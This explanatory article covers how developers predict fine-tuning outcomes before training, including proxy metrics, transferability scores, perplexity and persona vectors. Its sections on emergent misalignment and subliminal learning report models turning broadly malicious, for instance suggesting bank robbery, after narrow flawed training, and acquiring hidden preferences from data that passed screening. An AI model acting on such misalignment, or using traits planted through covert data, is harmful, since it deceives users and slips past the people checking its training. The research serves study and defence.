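# Predicting fine-tuning outcomes before training: how far cheap proxies can be trusted

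## Fine-tuning, its outcomes and the cheap measurements used to predict them

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. For example, a developer might take a large language model trained on trillions of tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one) and train it a little more on ten thousand legal questions with good answers, to try to make it better at handling legal questions. The developer usually finds out whether this worked, and what else changed, only by testing the model after training, when the money has already been spent.

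Developers can try to predict the outcome of fine-tuning with a proxy, a measurement that correlates with the outcome but takes less compute than the full run, meaning the completed training and its evaluation. Researchers have tried the model's test scores before fine-tuning, its internal activations as it processes the data, another language model's judgement of the data, the first steps of the run, and smaller-scale runs. How much trust a proxy deserves depends on the kind of fine-tuning and on which outcome the developer cares about.

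### How fine-tuning changes a model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. Supervised fine-tuning takes a fixed set of prompts $x$ with example answers $y$ and adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the example answers become more probable. Training lowers a quantity called the loss:

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

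Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, and $y_t$ is the answer's token at position $t$. A token adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gives it probability 0.5, and 0.11 if the model gives it probability 0.9. The training program computes the loss on a batch of examples, shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it, and moves on to the next batch. The learning rate sets the size of each shift.

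Reinforcement learning supplies no example answers. The model writes its own, a grader gives each one a reward, and training makes the better answers more probable and the worse ones less so. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, set the two objectives side by side. The reinforcement-learning version is

$$L_{\text{RL}}(\pi) = -\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\left[A(x,y)\,\log \pi(y \mid x)\right]$$

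where $A$, the advantage, is the reward of an answer relative to other answers to the same prompt. Suppose the model writes four answers to a maths problem and one is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25, and subtracting the mean gives the right answer an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Researchers call this on-policy training, because the text comes from the model's own current output, and they call supervised fine-tuning on someone else's answers off-policy.

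A forecaster can inspect all the training text for a supervised run before it starts, but only the prompts and grader for a reinforcement-learning run. A reward also carries little information. *LoRA Without Regret*, a set of experiments by the AI company Thinking Machines, puts it at roughly one bit per answer, whereas the information in supervised training grows with the number of tokens. At that rate, ten thousand maths problems with 32 attempts each provide about 320,000 bits.

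Both kinds of training can update all the weights (full-parameter fine-tuning) or only a small addition to them. The usual form of the addition is LoRA, low-rank adaptation. It leaves each original weight matrix $W$ fixed and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product joins it:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The rank $r$ is the inner dimension of the product, and $\alpha$ is a scaling constant. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, full-parameter fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 65,536, or 0.4% of that. LoRA mainly saves memory, since full-parameter training has to store extra values for every weight and usually needs around ten times as many accelerator chips as running the model.

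Thinking Machines found that LoRA matches full-parameter fine-tuning on small and medium supervised datasets and in reinforcement learning, even at rank 1 in the latter. LoRA falls behind when the dataset exceeds what the added matrices can hold, and sometimes when batches are large. It also needs a learning rate about ten times higher than full-parameter fine-tuning does. These results cover how well the model learns the intended task, and the two methods do not match in everything else the model learns.

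### Three outcomes that can come apart

The score on the intended task is the outcome people usually mean when they ask whether a run worked. A second outcome is the loss of abilities that the model had before, which the literature calls forgetting (or catastrophic forgetting, when it is severe). Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, write the two as differences from the base model:

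$$\Delta_L = \text{Acc}_{\text{new}}(\text{tuned}) - \text{Acc}_{\text{new}}(\text{base}), \qquad \Delta_R = \text{Acc}_{\text{prior}}(\text{tuned}) - \text{Acc}_{\text{prior}}(\text{base})$$

$\text{Acc}_{\text{new}}$ is accuracy on the new task, and $\text{Acc}_{\text{prior}}$ is average accuracy over a set of earlier abilities, such as writing code, following instructions and refusing harmful requests. One comparison used the same 7-billion-parameter model and the same tool-use data, with two settings of learning rate and batch size. The gentler setting scored 1.03 percentage points lower on tool use but 9.27 points higher on earlier abilities. A perfect forecast of $\Delta_L$ would have been nearly the same for both runs.

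Researchers disagree about what drives forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning preserves old abilities much better than supervised fine-tuning at equal new-task performance, and they traced this to how far the tuned model's output distribution moves from the original on the new task. A curve fitted to that distance explained 71% of the variance in forgetting across their language models. Joshi and colleagues answer that ordinary supervised fine-tuning causes little forgetting when the learning rate is chosen to preserve old abilities. Poorly chosen settings may not fully explain the difference between the methods, since Shenfeld's team also trained dozens of models per method under varied settings. Either way, training settings matter, so a forecast of forgetting based only on the model and the data is incomplete. The distance measure can't supply the missing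 information before training starts, because computing it requires a model that has already undergone some fine-tuning.

Averages can hide forgetting too. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) describes an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model after training on legal data. Its scores on a standard knowledge test and an instruction-following test barely changed (+0.4% and +0.7%), but its robustness across languages fell by 16.4%. Even the score on a single test can hide forgetting, because it stays the same if a model newly fails ten questions and newly passes ten others. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) therefore measures forgetting by counting the questions a model answered correctly before training and wrongly after.

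The remaining outcome is an unintended change in behaviour, such as more flattery, more deception or a strange new preference. This differs from lost ability, but the two are easy to confuse because a model that has become worse at following a question may also give answers that look bad. Two phenomena have made unintended behaviour change the hardest outcome to forecast.

### Emergent misalignment and subliminal learning

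Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrowly flawed data. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with security holes and the model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI with bad advice. They generated 6,000 user questions in each of several fields, including car maintenance, and paired them with wrong answers. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, GPT-4o trained on the wrong car advice began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Models fine-tuned on correct answers showed no such change.

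Someone reading the car advice would notice that it is bad, but could not easily tell how far training on it would spread bad behaviour to other topics. Subtly wrong answers produced slightly more misalignment than cartoonishly wrong ones. The size of the effect also varies a great deal with the model. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models on the same thirteen datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour on prompts outside the training domain. On their scale, 0 means no change from the base model and 1 means the worst attainable rate. Ministral-3-14B averaged 0.565 and Qwen3.8-27B averaged 0.001, with no clear relation to model size. Ministral also lost 6.67 points of general capability, so part of its shift may be incompetence. Qwen's low score may partly reflect the LoRA set-up, which left much of the model's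 unusual architecture untouched.

Other experiments found large effects. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misalignment rates of 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% after fine-tuning on medical, financial and sports data. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), the open model OLMo 3 7B gave aligned answers more than 95% of the time before training on wrong advice, and misaligned answers more than 40% of the time afterward. But Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment and found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the dataset. Once they controlled for response length, they found little support for reports that a small amount of good data quickly reverses it. A forecaster trained on one set of emergent-misalignment experiments could therefore learn quirks of how the datasets were built.

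In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from data that show no visible sign of it. In the standard experiment, the experimenters instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and have it continue sequences of random-looking numbers. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers. They then fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the same base model, on the rest and ask it for its favourite animal. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) did this with 25,800 number sequences in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. The student answered "cat" 3% of the time after full-parameter fine-tuning and 87% of the time after fine-tuning with LoRA at rank 1.

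The training file was the same in both cases, so no reading of the file, however expert, could have told 3% from 87%.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, had earlier reported that the effect peaks at intermediate ranks and vanishes under full-parameter training. Feng and colleagues dispute this. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, transfer fell steadily as rank rose, and full-parameter training could also transmit the trait, given orders of magnitude more data. Other findings by Nief and colleagues suggest that the effect is fragile. A student fine-tuned on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when tested with the same system prompt (the instruction at the top of a conversation) used in training. With an empty system prompt, it mentioned them in 12.9%, not far above the untrained model's 8.9%.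 In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), the prompted-teacher recipe produced meaningful transfer in only one of four models tested.

Reading the training data gives some information about how fine-tuning will turn out, but it leaves out the model and the training settings. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on innocuous-looking text, and the share of answers naming Ronald Reagan as its favourite leader rose from 9.4% to 98.4%. A keyword search and a language-model judge had both flagged nothing in that text. However, the experimenters had already screened the data by keyword and by meaning, with people and language models, before they tested those same kinds of detector, so the result is weaker evidence against reading the data than it looks. Feng and colleagues also cite follow-up work on similar data, built from ordinary instructions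 instead of numbers, in which judges and human readers could often find traces of the preference. The more moderate position in *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) seems about right: inspecting data at face value often does not settle whether misalignment will emerge.

### What a proxy replaces

König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, provide a useful way of thinking about what goes missing. They treat a question about training as a question about cause and effect. Take a training recipe $\psi$, a change to it $a$ (the treatment), and an outcome $y$. The quantity of interest is

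$$\tau(a, y; \psi) = \mathbb{E}[y(a) \mid \psi] - \mathbb{E}[y(\emptyset) \mid \psi]$$

that is, the expected outcome with the change minus the expected outcome without it. At full scale nobody can afford to measure this, so researchers swap out a part of the experiment.

Researchers may train a model with 1 billion parameters in place of one with 90 billion. The small model's result may not carry over to the larger one, which König's team call a threat to external validity. In one case it carried over very well, and a developer accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from runs with a thousandth of the compute. But several studies report that such extrapolations hold only while the mix of training data stays the same. Small models also can't show a behaviour that first appears above a certain size. Checking whether an extrapolation is sound requires training at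 least a few larger models.

Swapping the treatment means keeping the target model but using a treatment that takes less compute, such as fine-tuning on a set of documents when the real question is about pre-training on them. This threatens construct validity, because the experiment may measure a different effect. In privacy research, for example, fine-tuning experiments overstate how much private text a model would leak after seeing it once in pre-training, because fine-tuning usually repeats the same examples several times and repetition promotes memorisation. Using LoRA in place of full-parameter fine-tuning is also a treatment swap. In the cat experiment, a developer who used the rank-1 run to predict the full-parameter run would have forecast 87% and got 3%.

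Researchers also substitute an easier measurement for the outcome itself, typically recording loss on held-out text when they care about task performance. Forecasts of behaviour rely heavily on such substitutes. Chen and colleagues score misalignment with multiple-choice questions because these are easy to mark. When they removed suspicious examples from real training data, the retrained models mostly did better on the multiple-choice test but showed little advantage in an automated audit of open-ended conversations. Domingues and colleagues compared their long test with the eight free-form questions that the field adopted from the original experiment. Training on insecure code produced a score of 0.00 on the eight questions but a shift of 0.18 in discriminatory answers.

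Many low-compute forecasts fit a relation between some measurement and the results of past runs, then use it to predict the result of a new run without any experiment on the target. König and colleagues class this kind of work as observational, and its characteristic weakness is confounding. For instance, newer models tend to differ from older ones in both architecture and training data, so it is hard to tell from past runs which of the two made the difference.

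Roughly in order of cost, the families of proxy are these:

1. Scores on the untrained model, which require only a set of test questions and the model as it stands.
2. Activation readouts, in which the untrained model processes the training examples and researchers measure how far its activations lean along a trait direction, one associated with a behaviour such as flattery.
3. Forecasts by a language model that reads a sample of the data and states how probable a given outcome is.
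4. Imitations of fine-tuning, which add a summary of the data's activations to the untrained model while it answers test questions.
5. Probe runs, meaning a short, standardised first stretch of training whose measurements feed a forecast.
6. Complete runs on a proxy model (a smaller model trained in place of the one that matters) or with a cheaper method such as LoRA.

This order is approximate, since a full run on a tiny model can take less compute than the first part of a run on a huge one. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang and colleagues report that imitating a LoRA run took 449 seconds on one chip, compared with 2,519 seconds for the actual run. On another model, the times were 708 and 7,371 seconds. Both LoRA runs were already small jobs.

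### How to measure whether a forecast was right

Suppose a developer forecasts the test scores of four runs and then completes all four.

| Run | Forecast score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 60 |
| B | 55 | 66 |
| C | 60 | 64 |
| D | 65 | 74 |

Root-mean-square error measures the typical size of an error, in the units of the score. It is the square root of the average squared error. The errors here are −10, −11, −4 and −9. Their squares average 79.5, so the root-mean-square error is 8.9 points. Squaring makes one large error count for more than several small ones that add up to the same total.

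Pearson correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line, from −1 through 0 (no linear relation) to 1. To calculate it, we multiply each forecast's difference from the average forecast by the matching outcome's difference from the average outcome, and add up these products. We then divide the total by the square root of the product of the two sums of squared differences. For the runs in the table, this gives $100/\sqrt{125 \times 104} = 0.88$. Spearman correlation is the same calculation on ranks. The forecasts rank the runs 1, 2, 3, 4 and the outcomes rank them 1, 3, 2, 4, which gives 0.80. A strong negative correlation is as useful for prediction as an equally strong positive one. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports an average Spearman correlation of −0.73 between a test prompt's distance from the training data, measured in the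 model's activations before fine-tuning, and the misbehaviour the prompt draws out afterwards, so prompts closer to the training data tended to draw out worse answers.

Correlations depend on which runs are in the sample. Without run D, the Pearson correlation drops from 0.88 to 0.65, even though the other three forecasts are unchanged. A study that mixes very poor runs with very good ones will therefore report a higher correlation than a developer should expect when choosing among a few serious candidates.

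Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs of runs that the forecast ranks in the correct order. Four runs make six pairs, and the forecast gets every pair right except B against C, so its accuracy is 5/6, or 83%. Guessing would give 50%. In Domingues et al., the long test and the inherited eight questions ranked 21% of dataset pairs in opposite order, so using either measure to forecast the other would give a pairwise accuracy of 79%. Pairwise accuracy is easy to interpret, but it counts an error between two nearly equal runs the same as an error between a very good run and a very bad one.

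When the outcome is yes or no, such as whether the model became misaligned, the corresponding measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that the forecaster ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose two runs turned out misaligned, with forecast probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and two did not, with 0.5 and 0.2. Pairing each misaligned run with each of the other two gives four pairs. The forecaster ranks the misaligned run higher in three of them (all but 0.3 against 0.5), so the AUROC is 0.75. Chance would give 0.5. Chen and colleagues' best forecaster reached 0.801.

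Spearman correlation, pairwise accuracy and AUROC depend only on order. Dividing all four probabilities in the last example by ten leaves the AUROC at 0.75, even though the forecaster now gives a 7% chance to something that happened. A calibration check or the Brier score would catch this error, because both compare the stated probabilities with what occurred. Pearson correlation also misses some errors in the values, since it ignores any constant offset or change of scale. Conversely, a low error in the values doesn't guarantee a useful ranking. A forecaster who predicts 66 for every run in the table has a root-mean-square error of 5.1, compared with 8.9 for the forecaster who ordered five of the six pairs correctly, but the constant prediction can't be used to pick the best run.

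A good ranking is often harder to get than accurate values, which can sometimes be corrected afterwards. The forecasts in the table are 8.5 points too low on average, and adding 8.5 to each cuts the error to 2.7 without changing the order. But the offset can be calculated only from completed runs, and the correction works only if the next run has the same offset. Whether the offset matters depends on the decision. A developer who wants the best of the four runs can use the raw forecasts, since they rank D first. A developer who launches only runs forecast to score at least 65 would have rejected run B, which scored 66.

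## Scoring candidate models before fine-tuning

A developer with a dataset often has several pre-trained models to choose from. The sure way to find the best one is to fine-tune them all and compare the results, but this multiplies the compute needed by the number of candidates. Researchers have tried to avoid this by giving each model a score before fine-tuning that should correlate with its performance afterwards. These scores predict only performance on the intended task, not forgetting or unintended behaviour.

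Most of the early work was on image classifiers, where the scores are called transferability metrics. The problems people later found with these metrics also occur with language models.

### LEEP

*LEEP* (Nguyen, Hassner and colleagues, 2020) proposes a score that needs only one pass of the new data through the old model. The old model must be a classifier, meaning it assigns each input a probability for each of a fixed list of source classes. These classes needn't match the new labels. The score measures how well the old model's probabilities can be used to predict the new labels.

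Write $\theta(x_i)_z$ for the probability that the old model gives to source class $z$ on input $x_i$, and $y_i$ for the new label. The first step estimates how often each new label goes with each source class:

$$\hat P(y \mid z) = \frac{\sum_{i:\,y_i = y} \theta(x_i)_z}{\sum_i \theta(x_i)_z}$$

The second step uses these to predict every label, and averages the log probability of the right answers:

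$$\text{LEEP} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\left(\sum_z \hat P(y_i \mid z)\,\theta(x_i)_z\right)$$

For example, a source model might have two classes, "tabby" and "wolf", and be given four pictures labelled cat, cat, dog and dog. It assigns the pictures the probabilities (0.9, 0.1), (0.8, 0.2), (0.3, 0.7) and (0.2, 0.8). The "tabby" probabilities add up to 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7 for the cats and 0.5 for the dogs, so a picture in that class is a cat with probability 1.7/2.2 = 0.77. The "wolf" probabilities add up to 0.3 for the cats and 1.5 for the dogs, so a picture in that class is a cat with probability 0.3/1.8 = 0.17.

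For the first picture, the predicted probability of "cat" is 0.9 × 0.77 + 0.1 × 0.17 = 0.71. The same calculation gives 0.65 for the second picture, and the two dog pictures get 0.65 and 0.71 for "dog". The logarithms are −0.34, −0.43, −0.43 and −0.34, and the LEEP score is their average, −0.38. The best possible score is 0. A source model that gave 0.5 to both classes on every picture would be no help and would score log 0.5, or −0.69.

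LEEP requires labelled source data, as *A Multi-Stage Attentive Transfer Learning Framework for Improving COVID-19 Diagnosis* (2021) notes when applying it. Many models learn from unlabelled data and so have no source classes. A variant called NLEEP handles these models by clustering their internal features for the new data and using the clusters in place of source classes.

### LogME

*LogME* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2021) scores a model without using the source classes. The method runs the new data through the model with its weights held fixed and records the features, the vector of numbers that the model computes for each input. It then measures how well a linear model on those features could account for the new labels.

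The simplest way to do this would be to fit the linear model and see how close it gets. But with enough features, a linear model can fit almost any set of labels, including random ones. LogME therefore averages over all the possible weights $w$ of the linear model and doesn't rely on the best ones:

$$p(y \mid F) = \int p(y \mid F, w)\, p(w)\, dw$$

$F$ is the features, $y$ is the labels, and $p(w)$ is how plausible each setting of the weights is before seeing any labels. Statisticians call the result the evidence. The method assumes bell-shaped distributions for the weights and the noise, and chooses the widths that make the evidence largest. The score is the logarithm of that largest evidence, divided by the number of examples.

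Suppose, for example, that the linear model has only three possible settings, all equally plausible before the labels are seen. With model A's features, the observed labels have probabilities of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 under the three settings. With model B's features, the probabilities are 0.45, 0.03 and 0.03. B has the higher probability under its best setting, but it fits poorly under the other two. The evidence is the average over all three settings, so A scores higher, with 0.20 against 0.17 for B.

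Among the many other scores in this family, H-score rewards features that differ between classes and don't duplicate each other, and GBC measures how much the classes overlap in feature space. Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2024) note in their survey, *Which Model to Transfer?*, that researchers disagree on whether examples of the same class should have similar features or varied ones. Similar features make the classes easy to separate, but varied ones may indicate that the model will generalise. All the scores described so far assess the model before fine-tuning, but full fine-tuning changes its features.

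### How well the scores hold up

Papers usually judge these scores with Kendall's tau, which is the number of model pairs ranked correctly minus the number ranked wrongly, divided by the total number of pairs. A tau of 0 means that 50% of pairs were ranked correctly, and a tau of 0.5 means that 75% were. Most papers use a weighted version that counts pairs involving the best models more heavily, because the order of the worst models matters less. In *LogME*, the weighted tau ranged from 0.48 to 0.86 on nine image datasets and from 0.53 to 1.00 on seven language tasks.

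Other papers disagreed about which score was best. LogME beat LEEP in one paper and lost to it in another. To learn why, Agostinelli, Pándy and colleagues (2022) ran 715,000 experiments in *How stable are Transferability Metrics evaluations?*, varying the pool of candidate models, the target dataset and the measure of success. They found that the best score changed easily with these choices. The experiments overlap heavily, because most use different subsets of the same 17 or 19 source models, so their number overstates the amount of independent evidence.

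The best of the five scores depended on the task and the measure of success. LogME was best in 56% of experiments on choosing a source dataset for image segmentation (labelling every pixel of a picture), and NLEEP in 4%. In experiments on choosing a network architecture for image classification, NLEEP was best in 73% and LogME in 17%. But when success was measured only by the accuracy of the top-ranked model, LogME was best most often in the architecture experiments (53%).

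In a third scenario, researchers kept the source model fixed and predicted which target task it would do best on. They often built these tasks by taking between 2% and 100% of the classes in a large dataset. Agostinelli and colleagues found that ranking the tasks by class count alone achieved a weighted tau of 0.87, close to the 0.90 of the best scoring method, because tasks with fewer classes are easier. LogME scored −0.78. When every task had the same number of classes, the highest tau fell to 0.54 and LogME's rose to 0.46. Much of the earlier success had therefore come from differences in class count, which can be measured without a model.

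*How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric* (Singh, Hess and Vanschoren, 2025) reports a similar weakness in the standard benchmark for choosing between models. The benchmark's eleven candidates are mostly larger and smaller versions of two network families, and the largest usually performs best. A single fixed ranking, based mainly on size and used for every dataset, averaged a weighted tau of 0.91, against 0.57 for LogME, the best of the six scores tested. The team chose the ranking knowing which models tend to win, so 0.91 is inflated, but any developer could have thought of picking the largest model. When they removed the four largest variants, every score fell below 0.6 on four of the six datasets.

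In the same study, a bigger difference in score mostly didn't mean a bigger difference in accuracy. On a dataset of pet photographs, a LogME difference of 0.09 could correspond to an accuracy difference of either 2.5 points or 0.5 points. That makes it hard to decide whether a higher-scoring but more expensive model is worth the money.

All the candidates in this benchmark were also trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In *Benchmarking Transferability*, Kazemi, Rezvani and Baktashmotlagh (2025) retrained the same kinds of network on four other datasets. LogME's average weighted tau dropped from 0.53 to between 0.21 and 0.40. For ETran, a newer score, it dropped from 0.56 to 0.14 when the models were trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images. The one exception was a score called SFDA, which did about as well with models trained on flower photographs as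 with ImageNet models.

Kazemi and colleagues propose scoring each model by training it for two passes on labels it has predicted itself and measuring how far its weights move. They present this score as more robust, but its average over the five source datasets, calculated from their table, is 0.34, no better than ETran's 0.34 and slightly worse than LogME's 0.36 and SFDA's 0.37. It beats all three on two of the five datasets.

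The language results for LogME have the same weakness as the image benchmark. Singh and colleagues point out that RoBERTa came first on every language task they reprinted. Three of the perfect correlations come from ranking just four models. On the task with eight candidates, the model with the second-highest accuracy got the second-lowest LogME score.

### Language models of the same size

If the largest candidate usually wins, predictors are most useful for choosing among models of equal size. In *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) compared 50 variants of a language model with 1 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens. The variants differed in training objective, learning rate, and data selection and processing. The team fine-tuned every variant on three groups of tasks: commonsense reasoning, answering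 questions with a retrieved document, and answering questions from memory. They judged each predictor by its pairwise accuracy over all 1,225 pairs of variants.

Perplexity, which developers already monitor during pre-training, is the obvious candidate for a predictor. It is the exponential of the average loss per token on held-out text, so lower is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 0.25 would have a perplexity of 4, the same as guessing at random among four options. As models get larger, their perplexity falls and their results after fine-tuning usually improve, so it was reasonable to hope that lower perplexity would also predict better results among models of the same size.

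Zeng and colleagues compared it with two alternatives, span-filling perplexity and few-shot performance. For span-filling perplexity, they cut short stretches out of a text and measured how well the model restored them. For few-shot performance, they tested the model on the tasks with one or five solved examples in the prompt, without changing any weights. They also trained a classifier to combine all five measurements. The table gives pairwise accuracy.

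| Predictor | Commonsense | With a document | From memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token perplexity | 33% | 38% | 35% |
| Span-filling perplexity | 70% | 62% | 61% |
| Few-shot, commonsense | 57% | 57% | 53% |
| Few-shot, with a document | 70% | 77% | 70% |
| Few-shot, from memory | 44% | 45% | 47% |
| Learned combination | 75% | 73% | 75% |

Ordinary perplexity was worse than chance at predicting results on all three groups. Surprisingly, the best predictor of a fine-tuned score was not always the same test before fine-tuning. The few-shot test with documents predicted fine-tuned commonsense results better than the few-shot commonsense test did. A test of a model's memory for facts before fine-tuning was slightly worse than chance at predicting its memory for facts afterwards.

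Besides the proxy measurements, the learned combination needs results from completed fine-tuning runs. Zeng and colleagues trained it on 30 of the variants and tested it on the other 20, repeating this with 20 random splits. On those same splits, the few-shot test with documents scored 69%, 72% and 68%, so the 30 completed runs added about seven points on two task groups and almost nothing on the third. A classifier trained on one task group worked nearly as well on the others (71% to 73%), so a developer could reuse old results. But because the splits were random, the test variants closely resembled the training variants, and it is unknown how well the classifier would do on a new kind of variant.

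Predictions were also more accurate when the two models' scores differed more after fine-tuning. The team sorted the pairs into five equal groups by this difference. The few-shot test and the learned combination were right about half the time in the group with the smallest differences, and about 90% of the time in the group with the largest. Small differences were common here, since all 50 variants scored between 46.6 and 49.0 on questions with a document, and differences that small may be partly noise. Choosing the worse of two such models also lowers the final score only slightly.

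This suggests using the predictions to shorten the list of candidates rather than to pick the winner. When Zeng and colleagues ranked models by how many pairwise comparisons they were predicted to win, the best model was always among the top seven or eight. If the pool had 20 models, as in the other tests of the classifier, a developer could skip roughly 60% of the fine-tuning runs and still find the best model.

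### Why perplexity did worse than chance

Perplexity predicted the better model correctly only about a third of the time, and its accuracy fell as the true difference between the models grew. Something was making the models with worse perplexity perform better after fine-tuning.

One possible cause is the mix of training objectives. Some variants were trained to predict the next token, some to fill in missing spans, and some to do both. Next-token perplexity measures the task the first group was trained on, so it may penalise the others even if filling in spans is better preparation for fine-tuning. Consistent with this explanation, one variant trained only to fill in spans had the worst next-token perplexity of all 50 (3.3, compared with 2.5 for the best) but the highest commonsense score after fine-tuning.

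Differences in training objective don't fully explain why perplexity predicts poorly, because it also does so among models trained with the same objective. Zeng and colleagues published the scores of every variant, including 13 distinct ones trained only by next-token prediction. Among pairs of these 13, excluding ties, the model with lower perplexity was better after fine-tuning in 29% of pairs on commonsense, 49% on questions with a document and 32% on questions from memory.

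The next table splits the same published scores by what differs between the two models in a pair, for perplexity and for the few-shot test with documents. Each cell gives accuracy on commonsense, questions with a document, and questions from memory, in that order.

| What differs within the pair | Pairs, about | Next-token perplexity | Few-shot, with a document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the learning rate | 70 | 16%, 17%, 24% | 75%, 81%, 80% |
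| Only the objective | 100 | 27%, 40%, 38% | 52%, 71%, 61% |
| Only the data | 50 | 43%, 46%, 40% | 51%, 52%, 48% |

The learning rate matters most. In one set of five variants, all trained on the same data with both next-token prediction and span-filling, perplexity got slightly worse as the learning rate rose from 0.0001 to 0.001, going from 2.53 to 2.62. Yet the commonsense score after fine-tuning rose from 70.4 to 73.4, and the score on questions answered from memory rose from 35.6 to 38.9. The reason is unclear. One guess is that, because the variants seem to have started from an already trained model, a low rate preserved that model's perplexity but taught it less.

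The objective also matters, but not in a consistent direction. At a learning rate of 0.00025, the objective with better perplexity also had the better commonsense result in 15 of 21 pairs, but at the three higher rates this was true in only 5 of 62. A developer who responded to the overall result by always choosing the model with worse perplexity would therefore do well in some experiments and badly in others.

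These counts also make the few-shot test look less impressive. Apart from those trained purely on next-token prediction, all the variants with the two highest learning rates scored between 42.3 and 43.3 on it, and no other variant scored above 39.1. Much of the test's success comes from separating models with a high learning rate from the rest, and the developer already knows the learning rate. The test also distinguishes objectives to some extent on questions with a document, the task it directly measures.

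When only the data differed, neither predictor was better than guessing. This matters because choosing between data mixtures at a fixed size and with fixed settings is one of the most common decisions in pre-training. However, the experiment covered only about 50 pairs drawn from 15 models, many of them with close results. The published table also has some flaws, with two of its 50 rows duplicating others and one model scoring 0.15 on questions from memory when all the rest score above 34. A larger experiment with bigger differences between datasets might find a signal.

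## Measuring training data along trait directions in activations

To predict that a model will become more flattering or more hostile, a developer needs a measurement that links the training data to that behaviour, which test scores and perplexity don't provide. Such a measurement can come from the model's activations, the vectors of several thousand numbers that each layer computes for every token as the model processes text. Some directions in activation space correspond to recognisable behaviours. *Persona Vectors*, published in 2025 by Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues, describes an automated way to find the direction for a character trait and uses that direction to score training data before training.

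### How to extract a persona vector

A persona vector is the trait direction for a character trait, such as evil, sycophancy (insincere flattery) or a tendency to make up facts. The procedure needs only the trait's name and a short description, from which a language model writes instructions and test questions. The rest takes four steps:

1. The model under study answers the questions both with an instruction to display the trait and with an instruction to suppress it. One question for "evil" asks what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet that has a lot of cash in it.
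2. Another language model acts as a judge and scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait. The researchers discard answers that didn't follow their instruction.
3. For each remaining answer, they record the activations at one layer and average them over the answer's tokens.
4. They average the results over all the answers that show the trait, do the same for the answers that don't, and subtract.

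$$v_\ell = \bar h_\ell^{+} - \bar h_\ell^{-}$$

Here $\bar h_\ell^{+}$ is the mean activation at layer $\ell$ for answers with the trait, and $\bar h_\ell^{-}$ is the mean for answers without it. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) used 20 questions and five wordings of the instruction, which gives 100 answers per trait. They discarded incoherent answers because the direction would otherwise partly reflect the difference between readable text and gibberish.

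Every layer yields its own vector, so the researchers have to choose one. They test each vector by steering, which means adding a multiple of it to the model's activations while the model writes. They pick a layer where this raises the trait score strongly, usually one in the middle or somewhat later. Steering also shows that the direction affects behaviour rather than merely correlating with it. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, put an exhaustive version of this search at around ten GPU-hours per trait, but a developer can reuse the vector for every dataset they consider for that model.

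### The projection difference

To score a dataset, the developer runs its answers through the untrained model and measures how far the activations lie along the persona vector. They then subtract the same measurement for the model's own answers to the same prompts. For a training prompt $x_i$ with answer $y_i$, let $a(x_i, y_i)$ be the average activation over the answer's tokens, and let $y_i'$ be the answer that the untrained model writes. The projection difference is

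$$\Delta P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[a(x_i, y_i) - a(x_i, y_i')\right]\cdot \hat v, \qquad \hat v = \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

Here is an invented example with two components, though real activations have thousands. Suppose the evil answers average (5, 6) and the harmless ones average (2, 2). The persona vector is the difference, (3, 4). Its length is 5, so $\hat v$ is (0.6, 0.8). If a training answer gives activations of (4, 3), its projection is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.8. If the model's own answer gives (3, 1), its projection is 2.6. This training example contributes 4.8 − 2.6 = 2.2 to the average.

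The subtraction is needed because activations depend on the topic as well as the trait. The next table, also invented, compares sound answers about crime novels with dangerous advice about car repair.

| Dataset | Training answers | Model's own answers | Projection difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime novels, sound answers | 4.1 | 4.0 | 0.1 |
| Car repair, dangerous advice | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

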